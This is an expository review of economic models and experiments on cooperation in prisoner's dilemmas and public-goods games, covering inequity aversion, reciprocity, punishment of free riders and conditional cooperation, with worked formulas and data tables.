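In a larger prisoner's dilemma, the other N − 1 players share the benefit b of each person's cooperation. Cooperation then always raises the total by b − c, but each recipient gets only b/(N − 1). If at least one other person cooperates, a player should cooperate if

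λ[(1 − δ)b + δ(c + b/(N − 1))] ≥ c.

With b/c = 3 and δ = 0.5, the required λ rises from 0.29 in a pair to 0.47 in a group of 11. Barcelo and Capraro again found a change in the predicted direction, with 41 percent cooperation among 75 people playing in pairs and 26 percent among 78 playing in groups of 11.

Inequity aversion predicts a steeper decline here. Even if everyone else cooperates, the β required for cooperation rises from 0.25 to 0.77. Barcelo and Capraro point out that if the Charness–Rabin model includes concern only for the total payoff (δ = 0), it predicts the public-goods result correctly but predicts no effect of group size in the prisoner's dilemma. The model needs both of its motives to account for the two results.

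The prediction for the prisoner's dilemma also depends on beliefs. The other player in a pair may well defect, but at least one of the ten others in a group of 11 will almost certainly cooperate, which encourages a player who cares about the poorest member to cooperate too. The model predicts that he will be more willing to cooperate in the larger group if he thinks each person has less than about a 32 percent chance of cooperating.

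### Accounts without social preferences

*A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, 2013) proposes an explanation with no weights to estimate. It assumes that players first imagine everyone acting in the group's interest, then consider how likely others are to abandon this plan. In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 30 and c = 10, a player who abandons it can gain 10 cents, but will lose 20 if the other does the same. Capraro takes the probability of defection to be the possible gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, here one third. A cooperator can therefore expect ⅔ × 20 − ⅓ × 10 = 10 cents. The model predicts that players will cooperate with the lowest probability that gives both at least this amount, which is 50 percent. Capraro calls this result a *cooperative equilibrium*.

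Barcelo and Capraro extended the model to larger groups and compared it with their data.

| Game | Group size | Observed | Cooperative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods game, share of endowment contributed | 4 | 39% | 0% |
| | 40 | 69% | 35% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share who cooperate | 2 | 41% | 50% |
| | 11 | 26% | 0% |

The model predicts both directions correctly, but three of its four numerical predictions are far off. It also doesn't solve the central puzzle of why players cooperate when each could earn more by defecting, because it assumes that they will make only choices that meet the forecast.

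Capraro and Halpern compared a wider range of theories with six regularities from four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rises with the benefit and falls with the cost, and contributions to a public good rise with m and with N. The other regularities concern two games in which players compete by naming low prices or low claims. Among the existing theories they examined, only the Charness–Rabin model fitted all six. The Fehr–Schmidt model makes no clear prediction about N in the public-goods game. A common model of random error can't produce cooperation rates above 50 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, but observed rates approach 80 percent when b/c is 10. Capraro's cooperative equilibrium fails in one of the two competitive games.

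Capraro and Halpern say it is "not hard to see" that the Charness–Rabin model fits, but they give no proof. For the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold c/(b + c) shows that it does. For the public-goods game, suppose a player expects each of the others to contribute either everything or nothing, and let q be the probability that at least one contributes. He contributes if λ[(1 − δ)(N − 1)m + δq] ≥ 1 − m, which becomes easier to satisfy as m or N rises. So the claim is correct for these two games, but the test is lenient because it considers only the direction of each effect. The model's main weakness is that it predicts effects of the wrong size.

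Capraro and Halpern's own explanation is that people believe themselves to be *translucent*. A player who intends to cooperate thinks that, if he switched to defection, the other player might somehow detect this and defect too. Let t be the probability he assigns to being detected. Cooperating earns him pb − c on average. Defecting reduces the chance that the other cooperates from p to (1 − t)p, so it earns (1 − t)pb. He therefore cooperates if

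tpb ≥ c.

With b/c = 3 and p = 0.57, t must be at least 0.58. Such a player can be completely selfish. He mistakenly thinks that his choice affects the other player's, which is impossible when two strangers choose simultaneously through computers. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring this belief from everyday life, where others often do notice their intentions. They cite experiments by Gilovich and co-authors in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. But nobody had measured t in a social dilemma when Capraro and Halpern proposed the theory.

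In the public-goods game, the condition is tpm(N − 1) ≥ 1 − m, so translucency also predicts more cooperation in larger groups. In the larger prisoner's dilemma, however, the condition remains tpb ≥ c for every N, so translucency alone can't explain why Barcelo and Capraro found less cooperation among 11 players than between two. That result is missing from the list of six regularities.

A player who already knows the other's choice can't influence it, so translucency predicts that he will defect. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 90 percent of participants defected when they knew the other's choice and 63 percent when they didn't. Schneider and Shields, by contrast, found that between 27 and 57 percent of participants, depending on the game and the player's position, cooperated after learning that the other had cooperated, and cooperation was slightly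 higher overall than when the players chose simultaneously. After learning that the other had defected, only 1 to 8 percent cooperated. Concern for the lowest payoff explains both responses, whereas translucency explains only the defection.

In *Games With Tolerant Players*, Ghosh and Halpern (2017) proposed a third explanation for the same regularities, that people are content with somewhat less than the highest possible payoff. Someone who tolerates a loss of at least c will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and someone who tolerates a loss of at least 1 − m per unit will contribute to a public good. Neither condition contains b or N, so explaining their effects by tolerance requires a further assumption, such as that people tolerate larger losses when more is at stake.

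Capraro and Halpern also describe a choice outside social dilemmas that the Charness–Rabin model can't explain. A person either takes a sum of money from a stranger or gives the stranger the same sum. The total and the lowest payoff are the same in both cases, so anyone who puts any extra weight on his own payoff should take the money. In an experiment by Capraro, 25 percent of participants gave money to the stranger. Capraro and Halpern suggest that these people cared what others would think of them if the choice became known.

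## Reciprocity and punishment

Every preference model so far ranks divisions of money without regard to how they came about. Suppose an experimenter removes A's option to defect. With b = 30 and c = 10, an inequity-averse or social-welfare player with a ρ above one quarter will cooperate with A, just as he would if A had chosen to cooperate. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, objected that nobody feels grateful to someone for doing what he was forced to do. In his model, a player always defects against someone who was forced to cooperate, but may cooperate with someone who chose to.

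Intentions are harder to model than payoffs because they depend on what people expect. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, give the example of a player who can either end the game, leaving the other player with 1, or let her choose what happens next. Letting her choose is kind if he expects her to pick an option that gives her 2, but unkind if he expects her to pick one that gives her less than 1. So to judge whether he is being kind, she needs a belief about what he thinks she will do. In standard game theory, utility depends only on what players do, so Rabin turned to *psychological game theory*, an extension by Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti in which utility can also depend on beliefs.

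### Rabin's kindness function

Rabin measures a player's kindness by comparing what she gives the other player with what she could have given him, in view of what she expects him to do:

kindness = (payoff she gives him − equitable payoff) / (highest − lowest payoff she could give him).

The equitable payoff is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs she could give him, leaving out options that would make one of them worse off and neither better off.

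In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 30 cents and c = 10 cents, a player who expects her partner to cooperate can give him 20 cents by cooperating or −10 cents by defecting. The equitable payoff is 5 cents, so cooperating has a kindness of (20 − 5)/30 = ½ and defecting a kindness of −½. If she expects him to defect, she can give him 30 cents by cooperating or nothing by defecting, and the kindness values are again ½ and −½.

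Each player's utility is

U = own payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness).

In Rabin's model, a player gains from being kind to someone they think is kind and unkind to someone they think is unkind. Rabin doesn't say how much money one unit of payoff stands for, so the table uses one dollar per unit.

| What both players expect | Utility from cooperating | Utility from defecting |
|---|---|---|
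| Mutual cooperation | b − c + 0.75 = 0.95 | b + 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Mutual defection | −c − 0.75 = −0.85 | −0.25 |

When two players want to reciprocate, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If they expect cooperation, each sees the other making a sacrifice and wants to make one in return. If they expect defection, each sees the other refusing to help, and defecting satisfies both their resentment and their self-interest.

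Mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the stakes, but mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if c is no more than 0.5. For example, with b = $3 and c = $1, a player facing a cooperator gets 2.75 from cooperating and 3.25 from defecting. Rabin wanted fairness to matter less when more money is at stake. He thought most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar, but that the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million.

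The model divides kindness by the range of possible payoffs, so every act of cooperation has a kindness of one half, however much it helps the other player. The benefit b therefore does not appear in the condition for mutual cooperation, and the model can't explain why cooperation rises with b.

### Reciprocity when one player moves first

Rabin's model also works poorly when the second player sees the first player's move, because it allows an equilibrium in which the second player plans to cooperate whatever the first does. The first player cooperates, so she never has to carry out her plan to reward a defector. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger rule this out by having players revise their view of each other after every move. If the first player defects, the second must regard him as unkind, and she defects too.

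They also measure kindness in money instead of dividing it by the range, and they multiply the product of the two players' kindness by a number Y for how much a player cares about reciprocity. Their example has payoffs equivalent to b = 2 and c = 1. Suppose the first player cooperates, expecting the second to do the same. He intends her to get 1 instead of 0, and his kindness is half of that difference, or 0.5. If she cooperates, she pays 1 and raises his payoff by 2, which is worth Y × 0.5 × 2 = Y to her, so she cooperates if Y is at least 1.

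If he had expected her to defect, he would have intended her to get 2. His kindness would then be 1, and a Y of 0.5 would be enough for her to cooperate. A player with a Y between 0.5 and 1 therefore wants to cooperate if the other player expects her to defect, and to defect if he expects her to cooperate. In the only equilibrium, such players cooperate some of the time, which is two thirds of the time if Y is 0.75. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger interpret this frequency as the share of a population that cooperates.

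For any b and c, the same reasoning gives the threshold Y ≥ 2c/(b(b − c)). Cooperation becomes easier as b rises, which fits the evidence better than Rabin's version does. But doubling both b and c halves the threshold, so for a given Y, reciprocity matters more when the stakes are higher, which is the opposite of what Rabin intended.

*Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* describes a test in which participants played a sequential prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game and stated their beliefs. Second movers behaved as the theory of sequential reciprocity predicts. About 80 percent of first movers made choices consistent with either self-interest or reciprocity, and nearly all of the others were kinder than the theory predicts. The test is lenient for first movers because it accepts either motive as an explanation.

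### Judging the person

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, avoided beliefs about beliefs by assuming that people care what kind of person they are dealing with. Each player has a fixed type a, between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruists and negative for spiteful people. The weight he puts on another player's payoff, relative to a weight of 1 on his own, is

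(own a + r × other's a)/(1 + r).

A player with r = 0 treats everybody alike, but one with a positive r is nicer to people he believes to be nice. Actions reveal types, so he responds to a greedy offer because of what he infers from it about the proposer.

Levine showed that r = 0 cannot explain how people play the ultimatum game. To reject an offer of $3 out of $10 as often as they do, ordinary players would need a weight of about −0.43 on the proposer's payoff. But proposers come from the same population, and people that spiteful would demand $7, while most proposers demanded $6 or less. With a positive r, the same people can be fairly mild towards strangers but harsh towards someone whose demand marks him as spiteful. Levine prefers r = 0.45, with three types of people. The table gives the resulting weights.

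| Player's own type | Towards a spiteful person | Towards a normal person | Towards an altruist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful (20%, a = −0.9) | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| Normal (52%, a = −0.22) | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Altruistic (28%, a = 0.29) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

In this population, 72 percent of people would rather see a typical stranger earn less. Levine applied the same numbers to the last round of a public-goods experiment by Isaac and Walker. With these numbers, only the altruists should contribute, and only when m is high.

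| m | Group size | Predicted contributions | Observed contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 28% | 24% |

The fit is remarkably good, given that Levine took the numbers from other games. The model fits individuals less well, because it predicts that they give all or nothing, and most contributors gave only part of their tokens. The groups also stayed together throughout, so players had learned something about each other by the last round.

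### Withdrawing concern

Charness and Rabin's parameter θ represents reciprocity much more simply. If A has misbehaved, B reduces the weight on A's payoff by the same amount whether B is ahead or behind. Charness and Rabin estimated this reduction at about 0.11, which lowers the average weight from 0.42 to 0.31 when B is ahead and from 0.02 to −0.09 when B is behind. Allowing for this reduction improved the model's fit far more than allowing σ to differ from zero.

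The evidence comes from games in which B faces the same two options but A has passed up different alternatives. In a model based only on outcomes, B's choice does not depend on what A passed up. The table shows how many B's paid 25 units to choose (750, 375) over (400, 400), with A's payoff first.

| What A gave up | Barcelona | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, A had no move | 48% of 48 | 50% of 32 |
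| (725, 0) | 38% of 42 | – |
| (750, 0) | – | 39% of 36 |
| (800, 0) | 38% of 42 | – |
| (550, 550) | 7% of 44 | 18% of 22 |

An A who gives up (550, 550) turns down a good equal split in the hope of getting 750, and most B's then refuse to help him. Charness and Rabin call this *concern withdrawal*. It is strong evidence against purely outcome-based models, including their own with θ set to zero. Their estimated θ understates the effect, since with their estimated error rate it implies that the share of B's who help falls from about 44 to 30 percent, much less than it fell in either city.

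An A who gives up (750, 0) or (800, 0) ensures that B gets at least 375 instead of nothing, and gains nothing himself. B's were, if anything, less generous to him than to an A who had no move. Across all the games in which B could pay to help A, 44 percent of B's did so when A had no move, 36 percent after a kind move and 11 percent after a harmful one. The 11 percent figure pools the two games in the table's bottom row, so it is not additional evidence. Charness and Rabin suggest that people feel less responsible for an outcome when someone else helped cause it, which might explain why help fell even after a kind move.

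Kindness did have an effect in one game where returning it was free. When B could raise A's payoff from 400 to 750 at no cost, 31 percent of Bs refused if A had no move, but only 6 percent of 36 Bs refused if A had given up an outcome that paid A 750 and B nothing. Gratitude may stop people from holding someone back out of a dislike of inequality, even if it doesn't make them pay to help that person.

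B's rarely did more than withhold help. Refusing to raise A's payoff to 750 would have punished A at no cost to B, but after A had given up (550, 550), 33 percent of B's refused, hardly more than when A had no move. People retaliated more readily when they had to hurt somebody anyway. In two games with three players, A turned down 800 for everyone and left C to decide which of A and B would get 1,200 and which would get a low payoff of 100 or 200. C received 400 either way. Of the 36 C's, 83 percent gave A the low payoff, including most of those whose choice reduced the smallest payoff in the group from 200 to 100.

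It isn't clear what standard people use to judge behaviour. Charness and Rabin count an action as misbehaviour if it puts self-interest ahead of social welfare. Falk and Fischbacher's *A theory of reciprocity* combines concern for intentions with concern for outcomes. In an earlier version of this model, as Charness and Rabin describe it, people resent someone who won't share equally but forgive someone who merely refuses to end up behind. Both standards fitted the data about equally well.

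### The demerit model

In an appendix, Charness and Rabin replace θ with a theory of who deserves concern. A player earns demerits if the weight on social welfare that would explain his actions is below λ*, the weight that a decent person should put on it, and his demerits equal the shortfall.

With b = 30, c = 10 and δ = 0.5, a player who defects against a cooperator can't have a λ above 0.29. If the standard is 0.5, he earns at least 0.21 demerits. Other players then give his payoff less weight in the total and worry less about him if he is the poorest. With a further parameter, they can also value his losses, so that they will pay to hurt him.

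If every player's λ is at least as high as the standard, every equilibrium of the social-welfare model is also an equilibrium of this model. If the standard is very high, mutual defection may be the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, because no player meets the standard for deserving cooperation. Demerits can't fall below zero, so players never reward exceptional kindness, which is consistent with most of the experiments. Charness and Rabin regard the model as a way to think about their findings, not as something to fit to data. It has too many free parameters and assumes everyone has the same preferences.

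### Does kindness bring rewards?

In *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma*, Clark and Sefton (2001) varied the payoffs, the number of repetitions and the country, and found that the first mover's choice affected the second mover's cooperation more than anything else. They concluded that cooperation reflects reciprocation rather than unconditional altruism. This seems at first to contradict the finding that positive reciprocity is weak, but reciprocation became less common as it became more expensive.

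The result counts against unconditional altruism, but it doesn't show that second movers care about intentions, because inequity aversion and concern for the lowest payoff can also lead people to cooperate only with cooperators. A stronger test would compare how second movers respond to voluntary and forced cooperation.

In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had participants play eight sequential dilemmas with different payoffs. Few second movers cooperated conditionally in all eight, and most changed their strategy from game to game. This suggests that they weighed the cost of returning a favour rather than following a fixed rule of returning it. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model and the outcome-based models all imply that people weigh this cost.

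Later experiments separated intentions from outcomes by letting a random device make the first move. In 2008, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher used a game in which the first mover could give money to the second or take it away, and the second could then reward or punish the first. Second movers rewarded and punished much less when the device had chosen for the first mover. Positive reciprocity therefore exists, though Charness and Rabin barely found it. They may have found less because their B players made a single yes-or-no choice without learning what A had done.

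### Punishing free riders

Withdrawing concern is a poorly targeted response to free riding in a public-goods game. Everybody benefits equally from the pool, so a contributor who stops giving to hurt a free rider also hurts the other contributors. Fehr and Gächter (2000) therefore let players see each group member's contribution and then pay to reduce the earnings of particular members. They used groups of four with m = 0.4, as in the earlier examples.

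People paid to punish free riders, and punished them more heavily the further their contributions fell below those of others. A selfish person would never pay to punish somebody he is unlikely to meet again, so if everyone were selfish, the option to punish would not change contributions among strangers. When the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round, players who could punish contributed more than half their endowment on average, while contributions without punishment fell to very low levels. In groups that stayed together, contributions with punishment rose to nearly the whole endowment.

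Inequity aversion can explain this. Suppose it costs k dollars to take a dollar from a richer player. Punishing then shrinks the gap by 1 − k, so with two players, an inequity-averse player punishes if α(1 − k) is at least k. With the average α of 0.467 from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, that player would pay up to 32 cents. Social-welfare preferences without reciprocity predict no punishment, since nobody gains from it. Adding reciprocity at the estimated θ helps little, because someone with a weight of −0.09 on the other's payoff would pay only about 8 cents.

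Reciprocity explains the punishment equally well, because free riders are both richer than contributors and unkind to them. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) separated retaliation from inequity aversion in a three-person prisoner's dilemma with punishment. In one condition, each unit a player spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by only one unit. This left the gap between the two players unchanged, so an inequity-averse player had no reason to punish. Cooperators still punished defectors, and even spent more on it than when punishment was cheaper. This result clearly favours retaliation over inequity aversion.

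It also rules out some models of reciprocity. In Levine's model, nobody cares more about another person's payoff than about his own, so nobody would give up a dollar to destroy a dollar of someone else's. Nobody would in the simple Charness–Rabin model either, whatever the value of θ. Its two weights always add up to 1, so utility falls by 1 when both players lose a dollar. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model allows one-for-one punishment if Y is large enough, and so does the demerit model if players value a wrongdoer's losses enough.

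Cooperators aimed almost all their punishment at defectors. The Bolton–Ockenfels model can't explain this targeting, because a player who cares only about his share of the total has no reason to choose one target over another. Some defectors also punished cooperators, but they stopped when punishment could no longer change the difference in earnings. They seem to have wanted to get further ahead, which fits competitive preferences.

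Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public-goods experiment with student groups in 16 cities, letting players spend one token to take three from another member. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, people punished mostly free riders. In others, including Athens and Muscat, they also punished many people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, which the researchers call *antisocial punishment*. In some cities, this was severe enough that the option to punish did not increase cooperation. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against tax evasion and similar behaviour.

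Neither inequity aversion nor social-welfare preferences can explain why anyone would pay to hurt a person who has contributed more and therefore earned less. Levine's model can explain it, because a player in the model will spend one token to take three from anyone whose payoff he gives a weight below −⅓, and the spiteful type gives even altruists' payoffs a weight that low. But Levine assumed a single distribution of types, which can't account for the differences between cities. Revenge is another possible explanation. Players did not learn who had punished them, but a free rider could reasonably suspect the high contributors and punish them in the next round.

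## Conditional cooperation and the decline of contributions

Most public-goods experiments don't let players punish anyone, so a contributor who meets free riders can only keep contributing or give less. If many people give less, contributions will fall from round to round even though few of these people are selfish. To test this explanation, researchers need to know how much each person would contribute at each level of the others' contributions.

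### Eliciting a contribution schedule

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, collected this information from 44 students in Zurich. The students played once in groups of four, with 20 tokens per student and m = 0.4, after all of them had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs. Each student first chose a single contribution without knowing what the others would give, then filled in the 21-line strategy-method table described earlier. Economists call a completed table a *contribution schedule*.

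A four-sided die then selected one member of each group. Her table determined her contribution, and the other three made their single contributions. Suppose those three contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the selected member had written 5 in the line for 6. She then contributed 5 tokens, which brought the pool to 23, and everyone received 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 tokens from it. She earned 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2 tokens. If she had written 0 in that line, she would have earned 27.2.

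Of the 44 students, 22 wrote schedules in which their own contribution rose with the others' average. Thirteen contributed zero whatever the others gave. Six wrote hump-shaped schedules, in which they nearly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

The single contributions only roughly matched the schedules. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average, but free riders also gave 2.0. Fischbacher and colleagues note that a selfish player may have a reason to contribute if he thinks the selected member is a conditional cooperator who will give more in response. At these payoffs, however, he would lose tokens by contributing if that member simply matches the average. An extra token raises the average of three people by a third of a token, so it would bring back about 0.13 tokens at a cost of 0.6.

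### How common conditional cooperation is

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional Cooperation*, pooled 17 replications of the experiment, with more than 7,000 participants. The original studies had not always used the same criteria to identify types, so they reclassified everyone into five categories: conditional cooperators, free riders, unconditional cooperators, hump-shaped contributors and everyone else. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people unconditionally gave more than a minimal amount.

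The table compares the first experiment with three others. Fischbacher and Gächter tested 140 more students in Zurich. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, applied Thöni and Volk's scheme to American online workers. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports the answers of Hungarians, mostly university students, to an unpaid online questionnaire.

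| Sample | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich, first experiment | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Zurich, second experiment | 140 | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| United States | 232 | 79% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| Hungary | 265 | 80% | 7% | 1% | 11% |

The high Hungarian figure is weak evidence because generosity cost the respondents nothing. Forty-three percent of them matched the others' contributions exactly at every level, compared with 9 percent in each of the Zurich experiments, where students contributed real money.

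The American figure depends on a broad definition, since a schedule that rises only a little still counts as conditional cooperation. Eichenseer and Moser also used a computer to group similar schedules. Forty percent of participants fell into a group that matched the others' contributions, 39 percent into a group whose contributions rose more slowly than the others', and 19 percent into a group that gave little or nothing. The Hungarian paper rejects the label "cooperators" for people who consistently give less than others and calls them conditional free riders. By its stricter standard, 59 percent of the Hungarians were perfect or more generous conditional cooperators.

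It is not yet clear how much the shares of each type vary between countries, because most of the data come from the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Germany. *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, FORRT's record of replications, reports that Herrmann and Thöni found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as in Switzerland, but a different distribution of the other types.

### The shape of the schedules

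Most conditional cooperators follow the others' average but fall short of it. In the first Zurich experiment, only 12 percent of the entries in their tables were above the average they were responding to. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. In the second experiment, the average schedule of all participants was approximately

contribution = 0.96 + 0.425 × others' average.

When the others gave 10 tokens, participants therefore gave about 5.2, and when the others gave 20, they gave about 9.5. These averages include the free riders, who gave nothing. If the conditional cooperators, 55 percent of the sample, accounted for all of this increase, their contributions would rise by about 0.77 tokens for each additional token the others gave.

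Neither of the main preference models predicts this shape. A player filling in the table knows only the others' average contribution, and an average of 10 could mean that they gave 0, 10 and 20. By the rules derived earlier, the Charness–Rabin player would then give 20 and the Fehr–Schmidt player nothing. People who are unsure how the contributions are distributed should therefore give more than the average under the Charness–Rabin model and less under the Fehr–Schmidt model.

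The shortfall is thus evidence for inequity aversion, but the Fehr–Schmidt model allows for too few conditional cooperators. In the 1999 distribution, 60 percent of people have a β too low for them ever to contribute at m = 0.4, yet at least half of the participants in each of the four samples had rising schedules. Both models also predict that anyone willing to contribute will exactly match the others when the others all give the same amount. People may stop short of this because their dislike of being ahead grows with the size of the lead, which would make a small lead worth keeping for the money.

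The hump-shaped schedules are harder to explain, because neither model gives a player a reason to contribute less when everyone else contributes more. Rising schedules also count against altruism and the pleasure of giving as general explanations because, as Gächter (2007) points out in *Conditional Cooperation*, neither motive depends on how much others cooperate.

### How imperfect matching leads to decline

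Suppose that four people play a series of rounds together, and that each begins by expecting the others to contribute 10 tokens on average. After every round, they revise their beliefs partway towards what they have just seen:

new belief = 0.6 × old belief + 0.4 × others' average contribution.

The table shows the average contribution in four groups. A perfect matcher contributes what he expects the others to give, and an imperfect matcher contributes 80 percent of that amount.

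| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four perfect matchers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Four imperfect matchers | 8.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Three perfect matchers, one free rider | 7.5 | 6.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Three imperfect matchers, one free rider | 6.0 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

In the second group, everyone expects 10 and gives 8. Seeing the others give 8, each person lowers his belief to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 and gives 7.4 in the next round. The others again give less than he expected, so beliefs and contributions keep falling by 8 percent a round. Contributions fall even though each person still gives 80 percent of what he expects from the others, and nobody has become more selfish or discovered that free riding pays.

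Fischbacher and Gächter tested this explanation with their 140 students. Besides filling in the table, each student played ten rounds in groups that changed every time, and stated in each round how much he expected the others to give. The researchers paid a small reward for accurate guesses. They could then compare each student's actual contribution with the one he had entered in his table for that belief.

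Contributions averaged 8 tokens at first and fell by about 0.64 a round. Students revised their beliefs much as in the example, giving a weight of 0.42 to what the others had just contributed and 0.57 to their own previous belief. These weights add up to almost 1, so beliefs would have stayed nearly constant if students had contributed exactly what they expected of others. Growing pessimism alone could have lowered contributions by at most 14 percent over the remaining nine rounds.

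Fischbacher and Gächter simulated the experiment under different assumptions. Simulated players who contributed exactly what they expected others to contribute, and who revised their beliefs as the students did, kept contributing about 8 tokens. When the simulated players used the students' real schedules instead, contributions fell almost exactly as they had in the laboratory. Contributions fell much faster when these players expected each round to be like the last one, so slow revision of beliefs keeps cooperation going for longer.

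The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Fischbacher and Gächter had estimated the simulation's equations for beliefs and contributions from the same ten rounds. The schedules also predicted individual contributions imperfectly. A student's belief affected his contribution beyond the amount his schedule prescribed for that belief. The estimated weight was 0.24 on the prescribed amount and 0.67 on the belief itself. Students were therefore closer to perfect matching in the repeated game than in their schedules. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some were trying to encourage cooperation among the people they might meet later.

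They also concluded that contributions would decline even without free riders. When they gave all the simulated players the same average schedule, the decline was much the same until the last few rounds. But including free riders' zeros in the average made that schedule flatter. The contributions of conditional cooperators with a slope of about 0.77 would still fall, but more slowly, as in the second row of the table.

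### Whether the schedules stay the same

The explanation assumes that beliefs change while schedules do not. Fischbacher and colleagues first checked this by asking their 44 students to fill in a hypothetical table after the experiment, and the answers were almost identical to their earlier ones. In the larger experiment, half of the sessions began with the ten rounds and half with the table, and the order made no difference to the distribution of schedules. But this second check compares different people, each of whom filled in only one table.

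Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, therefore asked 134 participants in Trento for a new schedule in each of ten rounds of a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 to a partner, who received three times the amount. Partners changed every round, and everyone stated in advance how they would respond to each possible transfer.

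In the first round, about two thirds of the participants chose a schedule that rose with the first mover's transfer. Over the next nine rounds, many of them switched to transferring nothing whatever the first mover transferred, and hardly anyone switched the other way. Of those who began by always transferring nothing, 77 percent still chose this most often in the last five rounds. Among imperfect matchers, 48 percent still most often chose the type of schedule they began with, as did only 30 percent of perfect matchers, who had looked most like reciprocators.

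A schedule specifies a response to every transfer the first mover could make, so if preferences were fixed and depended only on payoffs, new beliefs about that transfer could not cause these changes. Participants did choose rising schedules more often when they expected others to cooperate. But the odds of choosing one still fell by about 16 percent a round after adjusting for beliefs, compared with 21 percent without the adjustment.

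Andreozzi and colleagues think it more likely that participants gradually learned that returning a stranger's cooperation brings them no benefit than that they stopped rewarding cooperation after discovering how many others would not reward theirs. Conditional cooperation declined no faster in the half of the sessions where first movers saw their partner's whole schedule, which should have made this discovery easier. Strategic behaviour can't be excluded, because people who played ten rounds in the same room had some chance of meeting again. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* goes further and attributes the decline mainly to players learning how to earn more.

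Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) review other studies in *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, and the results are mixed. Volk and co-authors elicited schedules three times over five months. Half of their participants were the same type each time, and 71 percent of these were conditional cooperators. Muller and co-authors repeated a public-goods game five times and found that only 37 percent of participants always chose the same strategy, although earlier choices helped to predict later ones. Brosig and co-authors ran sequential dilemmas three times within three months and found that conditional cooperation declined. The overall shares of the types can therefore be fairly stable even when many individuals change type.

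People also change type when the payoffs change. Gächter and colleagues tested 138 American online workers in the eight sequential dilemmas discussed under reciprocity. Only 13 percent cooperated conditionally in all eight, and another 13 percent always defected. Participants were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them little or hurt the first mover a lot, as theories based on preferences over payoffs predict.

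Such preferences don't explain every difference between games. Eichenseer and Moser's participants also played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which an inequity-averse second mover needs a β of only one third to return cooperation. Contributing to the public good takes a β of 0.6, so if inequity aversion explained both choices, nobody who defected on a cooperator in the dilemma should have contributed in the public-goods game. But of the 78 people who always defected in the dilemma, 44 were conditional cooperators in the public-goods game. Eichenseer and Moser suspect that some of them misunderstood the public-goods game, which is more complicated.

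Wolff (2017) identified another problem for the belief-based explanation. Any equal contribution is an equilibrium in a group of perfect matchers, just as it is among strongly inequity-averse players. Wolff found that real schedules also allow equilibria with positive contributions, and far more often than the Fehr–Schmidt model implies with its published parameters. If only beliefs changed, more groups should settle at positive contributions. The changes that Andreozzi and colleagues observed could explain why they don't, since a positive equilibrium disappears if enough people lower their schedules.

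### Sorting people into groups

If conditional cooperators stop contributing because others in their group contribute little, they should keep contributing when grouped with one another. Fehr and Charness describe a test by Gächter and Thöni (2005), who measured how much each participant cooperated in a one-shot game and then grouped participants with similar levels of cooperation. Contributions were close to the maximum in the most cooperative groups, intermediate in the middle groups and lowest in the groups of selfish people. Andreozzi and colleagues report that in sorting experiments of this kind, cooperation among unselfish participants remains high throughout.

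This is strong evidence that group composition matters, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is selfish and merely slow to learn. Contributions also held up better than imperfect matching predicts, since four people who each give 80 percent of what they expect the others to give should see their contributions fall even without a free rider. The most cooperative participants may have been nearly perfect matchers, or they may have cooperated partly to keep the others cooperating. Sorting can also raise people's expectations of their partners, so it does not separate the effects of preferences and beliefs.

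### Evidence from outside the laboratory

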